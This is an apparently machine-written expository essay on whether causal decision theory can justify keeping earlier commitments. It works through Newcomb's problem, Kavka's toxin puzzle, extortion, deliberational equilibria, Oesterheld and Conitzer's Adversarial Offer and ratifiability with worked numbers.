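# Causal decision theories that claim to keep earlier commitments: how to test the claim

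## Setting up the test: what a standard causal agent does and which commitments it can make

In causal decision theory, one of the two leading philosophical accounts of rational choice, a rational agent picks the act whose effects it expects to be best and gives no weight to good or bad things that the act merely indicates. Philosophers developed the theory in the 1970s and early 1980s, largely in response to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a predictor and two boxes. The puzzle is also the source of the main complaint against the theory, which is that agents who follow it tend to end up with less than agents who don't when other people predict their choices and reward or threaten them accordingly.

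The standard reply from causal theorists is that an agent who sees such a case coming should commit itself in advance, since committing has good effects and the theory judges acts by their effects. Others make stronger claims. Wolfgang Spohn argues that a better formulated causal theory already favours taking one box, and defenders of "resolute choice" hold that a rational agent can adopt a plan and then simply carry it out. These claims are hard to compare because their proponents differ over what the agent commits to and when. Comparing them requires a few shared cases with specific numbers and dates.

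### The causal rule

The version of the rule that David Lewis gave in 1981, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, scores each available act *A* like this:

$$U(A)=\sum_i P(K_i)\,u(K_i \wedge A)$$

Each *K* is a complete hypothesis about whether and how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does now. *P* is the agent's credence (degree of belief), and *u* is the value of what happens if the hypothesis is true and the agent does *A*. *A* does not appear inside *P*, so an agent comparing two acts uses the same credences for both, because neither act affects which hypothesis is true. Evidential decision theory, the main rival, uses the conditional credence *P*(*K* | *A*) instead, so anything good that an act is evidence of counts in the act's favor.

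The agent still takes into account what its acts cause. A student who believes that studying raises the chance of passing an exam can't use "I will pass" as one of the *K*s, since passing depends on what the student does. The *K*s should instead be hypotheses like "I would pass if I studied and fail if I didn't". Causal theorists have written the formula in several ways, but all of them lead to the same choices in ordinary cases and in the cases below. From here on, a *standard causal agent* is one that applies this rule afresh every time it acts, holding fixed everything the act does not cause.

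### Three cases

*Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced philosophers to a puzzle devised by the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box holding 1,000 dollars and an opaque box holding either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing. Before the agent chooses, a predictor fills the opaque box if it expects the agent to take only that box ("one-boxing") and leaves it empty if it expects the agent to take both ("two-boxing"). The predictor does nothing further. Suppose that it is right 90% of the time, whichever way the agent chooses, and that dollars stand for utility.

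If *p* is the agent's credence that the million is there, one-boxing has an expected value of 1,000,000*p* and two-boxing has 1,000,000*p* + 1,000. Two-boxing is better by 1,000 at every value of *p*, so a standard causal agent takes both boxes without needing to know how accurate the predictor is. An evidential agent needs to know the accuracy because it uses its credence in the million conditional on each choice. Here that credence is 0.9 conditional on one-boxing and 0.1 conditional on two-boxing, so one-boxing has an expected value of 900,000 and two-boxing has 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000.

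Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past?*, rejects causal decision theory but presents the case for it, partly through a friend who can see into the opaque box. The friend would tell you that taking both boxes leaves you richer whatever is inside, so you hardly need to ask. Carlsmith also points out an ambiguity in the theory, since an agent that notices itself leaning towards two boxes might revise *p* downwards and calculate again. In some problems, such revisions make the agent switch back and forth between options. Here they don't affect the choice, because taking both boxes comes out 1,000 ahead at any *p*.

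The philosopher Gregory Kavka published the toxin puzzle in 1983. A billionaire offers a prize to anyone who, at midnight tonight, intends to drink a certain toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin causes a day's illness and no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner checks for the intention at midnight, and the winner has the money by morning, hours before the time for drinking, and keeps it even without drinking. Kavka's prize was a million dollars, but here it is 10,000, and the illness counts as a loss of 500. By the afternoon the money has either arrived or not, and an agent who drinks loses 500 either way, so a standard causal agent doesn't drink. An agent who can see at midnight that it will have no reason to drink tomorrow can hardly intend to do it, so it doesn't get the prize. Kavka ruled out the obvious ways round this, such as hiring a hypnotist or signing a side contract that penalises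 not drinking.

The third case, extortion, will serve as the running example. A threatener considers demanding money from a victim. If the victim pays, the victim loses 100. If the threatener has committed itself to the threat and the victim refuses, the victim loses 1,000 and the threatener loses 10 in carrying out the threat. If the threatener never makes the threat, nobody loses anything. Once the threatener has committed, a standard causal agent in the victim's position pays, because losing 100 is better than losing 1,000.

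The threatener can do the same calculation. Suppose the 100 goes to the threatener. Then a threat is worth making whenever the chance *q* of payment satisfies 100*q* > 10(1 − *q*), that is, whenever *q* is above one in eleven. To deter the threat, the victim must convince the threatener that the chance of payment is no higher than that.

The closest published case to this one is the "mechanical blackmail" in Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), *Functional Decision Theory*. A blackmailer writes a program that will publish material damaging to both parties, at a cost of 1,000,000 each, unless the victim sends 1,000 within a day. Once the program is running, the blackmailer can't stop it. The blackmailer predicts victims perfectly and starts the program only against those who would pay. A causal agent that receives the blackmail letter pays, since 1,000 is less than 1,000,000, and it received the letter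 because the blackmailer predicted it would pay. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the same agent would gladly have paid earlier for something that bound it to refuse.

### Three dates, and what binding is worth on either side of them

That last remark depends on the word "earlier", and the cases can't be judged until it has a definite meaning. Three dates are enough.

The *evidence date* is when the predictor or threatener gathers the evidence about the agent that it will act on. This can come well before the prediction. A predictor who studies the agent on Monday, works out a prediction on Tuesday and fills the box on Wednesday has an evidence date of Monday. The *change date* is when the agent rewrites itself or adopts a commitment. The *act date* is when the agent takes the boxes, drinks or leaves the toxin, or pays or refuses to pay.

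On the change date, the agent engages in *binding*, which means doing something now that settles a later choice. The philosopher Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, describes it as the ability to commit oneself irrevocably to a future plan of action. The means may be an outside constraint, a rewriting of oneself, or a firm enough resolve. They differ in whether the agent still has a choice at the act date. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, takes binding to turn one's future self into an automaton, so a bound agent who ends up with one box never decided, at the act date, to take it. Carlsmith, answering a reader's comment, notes that people often think of commitment differently, since keeping a promise is still a choice. If a resolve leaves the choice open, a standard causal agent will reconsider at the act date and take both boxes, and a predictor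 who foresees that will leave the box empty. The calculations that follow therefore assume that a bound agent does what it bound itself to do.

In one version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can bind itself to one-box before the evidence date. The relevant hypotheses are then that the predictor will read the agent correctly, with credence 0.9, and that it will misread the agent, with credence 0.1. Binding does not affect which is true. If the predictor reads correctly, a bound agent gets 1,000,000, while an unbound agent, who will later take both boxes, gets 1,000. If the predictor misreads, they get 0 and 1,001,000 respectively. The causal rule therefore gives binding an expected value of 900,000 and staying unbound an expected value of 101,000.

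Those are the same figures the evidential theorist reached earlier, but here a causal agent can accept them too, because the binding is one of the causes of the prediction. The agent should be willing to pay up to 799,000 to be bound. With these payoffs, binding is worthwhile whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

If the change date instead falls just after the evidence date and everything else stays the same, the relevant hypotheses are again "full" and "empty". Binding has no effect on either hypothesis or on the prediction, and under both hypotheses a bound agent forgoes the 1,000 in the transparent box. The agent would therefore pay up to 1,000 in the afternoon to be rid of a device it would have paid 799,000 for that morning.

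Extortion works the same way, except that binding oneself to refuse helps only if the threatener is accurate enough. Suppose the threatener reads victims correctly with probability *a* and threatens exactly those it takes to be payers. A payer then expects to lose 100*a*, and a victim bound to refuse expects to lose 1,000(1 − *a*), because the threatener sometimes mistakes a refuser for a payer. Binding therefore reduces the expected loss only when *a* exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. At 90% accuracy, the payer expects to lose 90 and the refuser 100. At 99%, the payer expects to lose 99 and the refuser 10, so binding saves 89 on average if it comes before the evidence date.

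Once the threatener has committed, a victim who binds itself to refuse loses 1,000 instead of the 100 that paying would have cost, and the threat remains. Binding is also a mistake if the threatener has already taken its evidence and won't look again, even if the victim hasn't yet heard anything. The chance *t* of a threat then no longer depends on what the victim does, so binding costs 900*t* in expectation. Binding can therefore help only before the threatener takes its evidence, however late the letter comes.

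| Case | What a standard causal agent does at the act date | Binding before the evidence date, against staying unbound | Binding after the evidence date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem (90% accurate) | Takes both boxes | 900,000 against 101,000 | Costs 1,000 |
| Toxin puzzle (perfect scanner) | Leaves the toxin | 9,500 against 0 | Costs 500 |
| Extortion (99% accurate) | Pays | −10 against −99 | Costs 900 if a threat comes |

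In the toxin puzzle the evidence is the agent's own intention, so the change date can fall a moment before the scan. Kavka rules out every means of forming that intention except resolve, and the puzzle is whether a rational agent can resolve firmly enough. The ability to do so would be worth 9,500 to an agent who had it.

Critics and defenders of causal decision theory agree up to this point. Yudkowsky (2010), a critic, says in *Timeless Decision Theory* that all decision theories favour an irrevocable resolution to one-box made before the predictor's examination. Schwarz, who thinks that nobody can rationally decide to one-box, calls the point uncontroversial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the usual causalist view that cultivating a disposition to one-box can be rational even though one-boxing is not.

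Binding also distinguishes Newcomb's problem from some cases that seem to have the same structure. Suppose that a gene causes both throat abscesses and a taste for chewing gum, while gum gives some protection against the abscesses. Chewing is then evidence of having the gene, but it also protects the throat. A standard causal agent chews, by the same reasoning that makes it take both boxes. But, as Yudkowsky observes, it would have no reason to bind itself beforehand to avoid gum, because no commitment changes the gene. Early binding helps only when it can affect someone's evidence about the agent.

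### The cutoff

A standard causal agent that can bind itself will do so for cases whose evidence date falls after the change date, and for no others. We measure the stronger claims against this limit, which we call the *cutoff*.

Meacham describes a Newcomb predictor who makes the prediction before the agent is born. Even a causal agent with unlimited power to bind itself will take both boxes and get 1,000, because it can't act before the prediction is made. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) makes the same observation about a predictor who works from the agent's DNA at birth. Causal decision theory favours two-boxing at any later point, even for an agent choosing its policy in advance.

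Meacham was arguing against a defence of standard decision theory by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. They held that a bad result doesn't count against a theory if it happens only to agents who can't bind themselves. Even if that's right, it doesn't excuse the result here, because the agent with the prenatal predictor can bind itself and still ends up poor.

The best short account of what a causal agent would become if it could rewrite its entire decision rule is in the comments under Carlsmith's essay. A commenter called Dweomite imagined two convinced causal theorists, Alice and Bob, who realise that they ought to precommit to one-boxing, and then that they ought to precommit for the whole class of such problems. They end up with something much like the rival theories without ever doubting their own. Another commenter, dxu, replied that the result is known as "Son-of-CDT",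 and that it "continues to neglect correlations that existed prior to self-modification". Alice and Bob would one-box if the prediction was made after their conversation but two-box if it was made before, in the latter case even if, dxu adds, the predictor could foresee how the conversation would turn out. A third commenter, Vladimir_Nesov, compared this to a loss of values, because a causal agent stops caring about whatever it can no longer affect, and rewriting itself prevents further loss but doesn't restore what was lost.

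By causal standards, the dated rule is better than the plain rule "one-box whenever somebody has predicted you". The two do equally well in every case where the evidence has yet to be taken, but where it has already been taken, the plain rule gives up 1,000 in each Newcomb problem and 900 on each threat. The agent might still leave out the exception for those cases if it expects to meet none of them, or if writing the exception would take more effort than it is worth. If it then met such a Newcomb problem, it would one-box, but only because it had left out the exception for one of these reasons, since the causal rule gives it no reason to want that result.

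Critics such as Yudkowsky and Soares find the dated rule absurd. They argue that a correct theory should endorse its own use, but a causal agent has reason to drop the causal rule for future dilemmas and keep it for those already under way. They report that some causal theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept this and hold that inconsistency over time can be rational.

Yudkowsky also argues that the date of a commitment should not matter, because if the predictor is accurate, agents who committed early and agents who choose one box on the spot get the same money. A causal theorist will answer that the early committer caused the million to be in the box, whereas the other agent merely received it. Yudkowsky grants at that point that the case is not yet made. This seems right, because the argument assumes that only the payoff matters and not how the agent came by it, which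 is the point in dispute.

The arithmetic on the near side of the cutoff also has a weakness, because it assumes that the agent knows what sort of predictor is coming. Schwarz imagines "Newcomb's Revenge", in which a demon fills the opaque box for those who would *two-box* in Newcomb's original problem and leaves it empty for those who would one-box there. Everyone takes both boxes in the Revenge case. If the demon is 90% accurate, a committed one-boxer expects 101,000 and a committed two-boxer 901,000. Committing to one-boxing therefore loses 800,000 in Revenge, while it gains 799,000 in the original problem, so an agent who thought the two equally likely should not commit to one-boxing. One of Schwarz's readers objected that people reward trustworthiness all the time and hardly ever play the demon, which is probably true. But the agent would have to know this to justify a blanket policy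 of becoming a one-boxer "just in case".

### Four questions to put to any theory

A theorist who says that causal agents keep their commitments may mean no more than the early binding that everybody accepts. These questions bring out whether there is more to the claim:

1. What does the theory let the agent choose?
2. When does the agent settle that thing, relative to the evidence date?
3. Does the advice survive seeing the prediction or the threat?
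4. Would a standard causal agent adopt the theory for cases dated before the change?

We need to ask what a theory lets the agent choose, because an act is only one possibility. The agent might instead choose a decision (as distinct from the movement that follows it), a plan, or a *policy*, meaning a rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation it might observe. All of these can exist before the act, so it matters when the agent chooses and when the predictor looks. If the agent settles its policy on Sunday and the predictor looks on Monday, then a policy of one-boxing helps cause the million in the ordinary way, as causal theorists should expect.

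Newcomb's problem is a harder test when both boxes are transparent, so that the agent sees the million before choosing. Schwarz reports that many students who one-box in the original problem agree, after some discussion, that their reasoning also applies to this version. Their reasoning was about commitment from the start, whereas the evidential argument for one-boxing fails once the million is visible, because taking both boxes then yields 1,001,000 and taking one yields 1,000,000, whatever the evidence. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* has an exercise on an awkward corollary, that an evidential agent would pay the predictor 500 to keep the contents hidden. In the extortion case the victim always sees the threat before acting, so the evidential argument for refusing fails too, and an evidential agent pays just as a causal one does.

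Adoption concerns how an agent could come to follow the theory. In "cases dated before the change", the predictor or threatener gathered its evidence before the agent adopted the new theory. One-boxing in such a case gives up 1,000 and changes nothing else, so a standard causal agent will reject any theory that requires it, unless someone can show that the agent was wrong about what its act causes or about its own situation.

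A theory *passes* the cutoff if it favours one-boxing, or refusing, even when the evidence date comes before everything the theory lets the agent settle. It merely *redates* the commitment if its advice holds only because the agent settled something before the evidence date. We can tell these apart by moving the evidence date back, to before the agent's birth if necessary, while keeping the payoffs and the theory fixed. If the advice changes to two-boxing or paying at some point, the theory relied on an early commitment, and the date at which the advice changes shows when that commitment was made.

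The functional decision theory of Yudkowsky and Soares is useful for calibrating the test because it passes. The agent chooses the output of the mathematical function that its deliberation computes, and an accurate model of the agent computes the same function whenever it is run. The evidence date can therefore be as early as one likes, provided the predictor models the agent's reasoning rather than relying on a correlate such as a gene. The theory's advice also stays the same after the agent sees a full box or a blackmail letter. The drawback is that the link from the function to an old prediction is logical, not causal, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no worked-out account of how to reason about such links. A standard causal agent doesn't recognise links of that sort. If it were offered functional decision theory as a replacement for its own rule, the agent would accept only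 for predictors who had yet to examine it, and would go on taking both boxes with all the others.

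## Does longer deliberation change the choice?

Functional decision theory passes the test, but only by giving up the causal rule. A more modest proposal keeps the rule and has the agent think for longer before acting on it. When an agent notices itself leaning towards an act, it can score its options again using that information, since a predictor may have foreseen the leaning. Several causal theorists hold that a rational agent repeats this until the scores stop changing. If the process ever led the agent to take one box, or to refuse a threat, causal theorists would have their commitment without rewriting the agent.

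### Deliberation as a feedback loop

The philosopher Brian Skyrms developed the model in the 1980s and set it out most fully in a 1990 book, *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation*. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, reduces it to a loop:

1. Calculate the causal expected utility of every option from current credences.
2. Raise the credence that one will take the option that currently scores best, and lower the others.
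3. Revise the credences about the state of the world to match, using the known correlation between acts and states.
4. Repeat until nothing changes.

The loop stops at an equilibrium, where the agent is either certain of one act or sees nothing to choose between the acts it still thinks it might perform. How far the credences move in each round depends on the updating rule. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, gives this example, for problems in which all utilities are positive:

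$$P_{t+1}(A)=P_t(A)\,\frac{U_t(A)}{\sum_B P_t(B)\,U_t(B)}$$

The denominator is the value the agent currently expects, averaged over the acts according to how likely it thinks it is to perform each one. An act gains credence if it scores above this average and loses credence if it scores below.

Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought the standard example, Death in Damascus, into decision theory in 1978. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that they have an appointment tomorrow. Death's appointment book was written weeks ago, based on a reliable prediction of where the man will be. The man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and he dies if he is in the city listed in the book.

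Suppose the book is right 90% of the time, whichever city the man ends up in, and count survival as 1 and death as 0. Let *x* be his credence that he will be in Damascus. His credence that Damascus is in the book is then 0.9*x* + 0.1(1 − *x*), or 0.1 + 0.8*x*. Staying saves him if the book has Aleppo, and fleeing saves him if it has Damascus, so

$$U(\text{Damascus})=0.9-0.8x,\qquad U(\text{Aleppo})=0.1+0.8x$$

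If he starts at *x* = 0.2, Damascus scores 0.74 and Aleppo 0.26, so he leans towards staying. Say this takes him to *x* = 0.7. Now Damascus scores 0.34 and Aleppo 0.66, so he leans towards fleeing. With smaller corrections, he approaches *x* = 0.5, where both cities score 0.5. The balance point can be different in other versions of the case. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, uses one in which survival is worth 10 and fleeing subtracts 1. At 90% accuracy, the two cities tie when the man's credence in fleeing is about 0.44.

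If the book is 90% accurate about where the man ends up, he survives one time in ten, however he breaks the tie, so the score of 0.5 is not his chance of survival. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, illustrates the mistake with a bet about pets. An animal shelter tosses a coin and sends you two brothers, Tom and Tim, who are either both cats or both dogs. An even-money bet that Tim is a cat is fair, and so is one that he is a dog. But if you agree to bet on "dog" when Tom is a cat and on "cat" when Tom is a dog, you are certain to lose. Averaging the two fair bets gives the wrong answer because Tom's species, which determines your bet, is correlated with Tim's, which determines whether you win. Similarly, in Damascus, how the man breaks the tie is correlated with the book's prediction.

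### Egan's cases and Joyce's advice to wait

In 2007 the philosopher Andy Egan presented several unstable cases of this sort as counterexamples to causal decision theory. In one of them, Murder Lesion, an agent is deciding whether to shoot a tyrant. Some people have a brain lesion that gives them the nerve to shoot but also makes their hands shake, so they miss. In Joyce's version, 30% of people have the lesion, and 70% of those with it shoot, compared with 10% of those without it. Killing the tyrant is worth 10, missing is worth −10, and refraining is worth 0.

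The agent's initial credence that it has the lesion is 0.3, so shooting scores 10 − 20 × 0.3 = 4 and the causal rule favours it. But three quarters of the people who shoot have the lesion. Egan objects that the theory recommends an act the agent confidently expects to turn out worse than the alternative, when the rational choice is plainly to refrain.

Joyce replies that the score of 4 is out of date as soon as the agent notices it. Preferring to shoot is evidence of having the nerve, and therefore of having the lesion. The agent should update its credences on this evidence, and they will settle when its credence in the lesion is 0.5 and both acts score 0. It may then do either. On this view, the agent should evaluate its acts by their causal utilities at every moment, but it should act on those utilities only once they reflect all the available evidence about what its acts are likely to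 cause. It must also be able to believe, consistently with those utilities, that it will perform an act with the highest utility.

In his 2012 article *Regret and Instability in Causal Decision Theory*, Joyce objects that Egan gets his result by making agents bind themselves to a choice before they have used all the information they have. This amounts to advising agents to delay binding themselves. Once a predictor has examined an agent, the agent can learn more about its situation by waiting, but it gains no influence over that situation.

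Causal theorists disagree about some details. Joyce describes two ways of carrying out the third step of the loop, both of which end with the two acts tied. An agent that holds fixed how strongly shooting indicates the lesion ends up with a credence of 0.6 that it will shoot. If it instead holds fixed how strongly the lesion promotes shooting, it ends up at 0.4. Joyce leans towards the second version but admits to having no principled argument against the first.

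Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, thinks that causal theory doesn't need Joyce's requirement. Whenever the agent has to act, it should do what scores best on its current beliefs. If it must act on its initial beliefs, it should shoot, and if it has time for one more thought, it should refrain. Armendt thinks Egan is wrong to hold the theory to its first recommendation after the agent's beliefs have changed. He adds that thinking takes time and effort, and that equilibria can be hard to find in lopsided problems. He advises anyone who can see that a problem ends in a tie to "just pick". Arntzenius is stricter and requires a rational agent to be at equilibrium when it decides, partly because he thinks such an agent should never foresee regretting its decision. The two can disagree about what to do only where the ranking of the acts changes during deliberation.

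### Newcomb's problem and a threat already made

In Newcomb's problem the ranking never changes, because two-boxing is worth 1,000 more whatever the agent's credence in the million. Let *y* be the agent's credence that it will take one box. With a 90% accurate predictor, its credence that the million is there is 0.1 + 0.8*y*, so

$$U(\text{one box})=100{,}000+800{,}000y,\qquad U(\text{two boxes})=101{,}000+800{,}000y$$

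| Credence in one-boxing | Value of one box | Value of two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 820,000 | 821,000 |
| 0.5 | 500,000 | 501,000 |
| 0.1 | 180,000 | 181,000 |
| 0 | 100,000 | 101,000 |

Each round of deliberation lowers *y*, moving the agent down the table until it is certain that it will take both boxes. The agent also comes to expect much smaller winnings, but Armendt and Plommer both observe that this gives it no reason to change its choice.

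Under the updating rule above, an agent that starts at *y* = 0.5 needs about a thousand rounds to get down to 0.01. It doesn't matter whether it finishes, because it would take both boxes if interrupted at any point. An agent that starts out certain of one-boxing stays certain, because under this rule an act with zero credence never gains any. But two-boxing still scores 901,000 for that agent, against 900,000 for one-boxing, so the causal rule favors two-boxing even though the agent is certain it will one-box.

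Deliberation gives the victim even less relevant information in the extortion case. Once the victim has seen a committed threat, learning about its own inclinations doesn't change whether it should believe the threat exists. Paying scores better than refusing at every stage, so a victim that keeps applying the causal rule ends up deciding to pay, even if it was first inclined to refuse.

Deliberating before the threat arrives doesn't help either if the threatener has already gathered its evidence. Let *z* be the victim's credence that it would pay. With a 99% accurate threatener, the chance of a threat is 0.01 + 0.98*z*. The victim loses more by refusing a threat than by paying, so planning to pay looks better at every *z*. As *z* approaches 1, the victim's expected loss rises towards 99.

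Joyce does not claim that deliberation leads to one-boxing. In the 2009 talk he treats information about one's own likely acts as irrelevant in Newcomb cases, because two-boxing is better in every state. Armendt cites a 2018 chapter by Joyce for the view that an agent at equilibrium may pick any option still viable there, and in Newcomb's problem one-boxing is not viable. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, cite Joyce's 1999 book, *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, among other works, for the usual causalist advice to commit to one box before the predictor looks. This is compatible with the advice to wait, because before the evidence date an agent that has used all its information knows that committing will affect the prediction.

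Deliberation can switch an *evidential* agent from one box to two in Newcomb's problem. The idea goes back to the philosopher Ellery Eells. If whatever the predictor detected can influence the agent's choice only through its beliefs and desires, an agent that fully knows those beliefs and desires learns nothing more about the prediction from its choice. One-boxing is then no longer evidence of the million, and two-boxing is worth 1,000 more. Eells assumed that agents have this self-knowledge, whereas in Simon Huttegger's version of Skyrms's model they acquire it by deliberating.

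Khan shows that in Newcomb's problem, Huttegger's process reaches the same result regardless of the details of how the agent's self-knowledge builds up. In Death in Damascus, the result depends on those details. The argument works only if the agent can know everything about itself that the predictor relied on. If the predictor relied on something the agent can't know about itself, the choice is still evidence of what is in the box.

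We can now answer the four questions for deliberational theories. The agent chooses an act or, in Arntzenius's version, a mixture of acts with set probabilities. It settles the choice when it stops deliberating, which in Newcomb's problem and extortion is after the evidence date. The advice is to take both boxes and to pay, and it stays the same after the agent sees the prediction or the threat. A standard causal agent could therefore adopt such a theory even for cases dated before the change, because the theory would never require it to give up the 1,000 or to refuse a committed threat.

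### A seller who profits from causal buyers

Causal theorists can say that in Newcomb's problem their agents do as well as possible with the boxes they are given. Oesterheld and Conitzer wanted a case in which a causal agent could decline to buy and lose nothing, but chooses a purchase that loses money on average. In their Adversarial Offer, a seller offers two boxes at 1 dollar each, and a buyer may buy one of them or neither. The seller has already put 3 dollars in each box she predicted the buyer would not buy. Her predictions are 75% accurate.

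The box the buyer picks holds the money only a quarter of the time, so buying loses 0.25 × 3 − 1 = −0.25 dollars on average. But the buyer knows that at least one box is full, since the seller can't have predicted that it would buy both. Its credences that each box is full therefore sum to at least 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. Buying that box has a causal expected value of at least 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.50 dollars, so the causal rule recommends buying a box.

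Deliberating to equilibrium doesn't by itself avoid the loss. Leaning towards one box makes the other look better, so the buyer settles on equal credences for taking each. Each box still looks worth at least 50 cents more than its price, so the buyer won't decline. If the seller can't predict how the buyer will break the tie, the buyer picks a filled box half the time and makes 50 cents on average. If she can predict it with 75% accuracy, the buyer loses 25 cents on average, just as it would have without deliberating.

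A causal theorist might therefore insist that a rational buyer is unpredictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the seller needs very little accuracy. If she is right 60% of the time, she can still profit by putting between $2 and $2.50 in the box instead of $3. People are predictable enough for this, judging by an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61% more rounds than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. A deterministic computer program is completely predictable to a seller who has read its source code.

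Tossing a coin would help the buyer, but the seller can deter this by emptying both boxes whenever she sees the buyer randomise. Tossing a coin then *causes* a loss, so a causal agent won't do it, and the original problem returns.

In the two-stage version, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer can't commit itself on Monday to what it will do on Tuesday. It expects to buy a box, though it may not know which one, and, as an onlooker would, it expects that purchase to lose 25 cents on average. It therefore pays the 20 cents, although it could have kept its money by turning down both offers.

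This means the cutoff needs qualifying. Paying to cancel the sale is a form of binding, because it settles what the agent will do on Tuesday, and a standard causal agent pays for it a day after the evidence date. The agent has no such reason to bind itself late in Newcomb's problem or extortion, because there it expects to do what is best whatever the prediction was. In the Adversarial Offer, no act is best whatever the prediction was, so the agent can foresee that its later choice will probably go badly. It will bind itself late to stay out of such a problem, but that gives it no reason to one-box or to refuse a threat. The agent might not even choose to buy nothing. If it could also bind itself on Monday to buy a particular box, the causal rule would favour doing that over cancelling, by the same calculation as on Tuesday.

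*Frustration and Delay* describes a related case with larger sums. One of two boxes contains a million dollars, and a brain scan has already detected which box the agent will eventually take. The agent can take a box now, or accept 1,000 dollars with no further conditions and choose a box in five minutes. An agent who follows causal decision theory declines the 1,000 dollars and takes a box now, and so foreseeably ends up 1,000 dollars poorer than if they had waited.

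Causal theorists could respond that advice can reasonably change over time, as it does in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept this in that case, where the agent loses its influence over the box when the predictor looks. But the agent loses no such influence between Monday and Tuesday. Its view of the purchase changes only because it treats a present choice differently from a future one. This argument is the stronger part of Oesterheld and Conitzer's case, since the loss of 20 cents is certain and doesn't depend on evidential reasoning about the boxes.

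Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, rejects the version of causal theory that the argument targets. On his preferred version, an option must maximise expected utility at the time of choice, after the agent has taken into account which way it is leaning. Neither box meets that condition, nor does declining, so the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how the indecision will resolve, the buyer makes a profit, shouldn't pay the 20 cents, and does better than an evidential agent, who buys nothing. If she can foresee it, the problem has no equilibrium. In that case Schwarz is tempted to say that declining is still better than buying, but he could also accept that no option is either permitted or forbidden. He thinks it reasonable to pay the 20 cents if the buyer knows they would otherwise stupidly buy a box. His reply makes the buyer's loss look less like a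 result of following causal theory, but the theory then gives a predictable buyer no clear guidance.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's own suggested repair is to let the buyer hold a range of credences and judge each option by the least favourable one. Such a buyer buys neither box, but still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where the worst case is 1,000 for two-boxing and nothing for one-boxing.

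Solomon appeals to risk aversion instead, using a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak. The agent starts from an option's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function *r* of the probability of doing at least that well. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², an even chance of 100 or nothing is worth 25. In Egan's Psychopath Button, Paul can kill all psychopaths by pressing a button but thinks that only a psychopath would press it. With Solomon's numbers, pressing scores 45 for a risk-neutral causal agent and −7.25 for a risk-averse one. Not pressing scores 0.

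Solomon's main example is the Frustrater, by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells. An agent can take an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes that together contain $100. The predictor puts the $100 in whichever box she expects the agent to leave, or $50 in each if she expects it to take the envelope. The boxes' causal values always average $50, so a risk-neutral agent never takes the envelope. With *r*(*p*) = *p*² and a 90% accurate predictor, deliberation instead ends in a three-way tie, with the agent about 85% confident that it will take the envelope.

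The same weighting helps less in the Adversarial Offer. At equal credences a box scores −1 + 3 × 0.25 = −0.25, so the buyer leans towards declining. But leaning that way makes it more likely that both boxes are full, which makes buying attractive again. If the seller's errors are split evenly between the other two options, the buyer ends deliberation only about 5% confident that it will decline.

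Risk aversion makes no difference to the two-boxing result. One-boxing scores 1,000,000 × *r*(*p*) and two-boxing scores 1,000 more, for any function *r* and any credence *p*. A victim facing a committed threat has no risk to weigh, because it knows the exact outcome of each option.

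## Does avoiding foreseeable regret support keeping a commitment?

An agent that deliberates longer still takes both boxes because, at every stage, it can see that it would do 1,000 better by switching. Some philosophers turn this thought into a separate rule that a rational agent should not choose something it can already see it will regret. The rule might help with commitments, since people often regret going back on their plans, but that depends on whether the regret comes at the moment of decision, after the agent has learned more, or at the end of the plan.

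### Options that still look best once chosen

Richard Jeffrey, an evidential theorist, introduced the idea of *ratifiability* in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision*, as Skyrms (1990) recounts in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*. In *Gandalf’s Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, Wedgwood defines an option *A* as ratifiable if no other option has a higher expected utility than *A* on the assumption that the agent chooses *A*. William Harper later made ratifiability part of a causal theory.

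In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing scores 1,000 more whichever choice the agent supposes it has made, so only two-boxing is ratifiable.

Schwarz argues for such a condition with the example of a decision-maker who reaches for a black box. She is nearly certain, correctly, that the black box holds two dollars and the white box beside it holds a million. She also knows that her choice doesn't affect the contents.

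Requiring ratifiability is a problem when no option is ratifiable. In Egan's Psychopath Button case, deciding to press the button is evidence that one is a psychopath and will die, which makes refraining look better. But deciding to refrain is evidence that pressing would be safe. Neither option is ratifiable, yet Wedgwood thinks refraining is plainly rational.

Wedgwood therefore proposes a rule that compares how badly each option would turn out relative to its alternative. He was inspired by Gandalf's remark to Frodo in *The Lord of the Rings* that we can't choose our times, only what to do in them. For each state of the world outside the agent's control, the benchmark is the average of the two options' values, and each option's score is its value minus the benchmark. An option's overall score is the average of its scores across states, weighted by the probability of each state *conditional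 on choosing that option*. If pressing the button is worth −100 to a psychopath and 10 to anyone else, and refraining is worth 0, pressing scores −50 and refraining −5. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing scores 500 and one-boxing −500, however good the predictor is.

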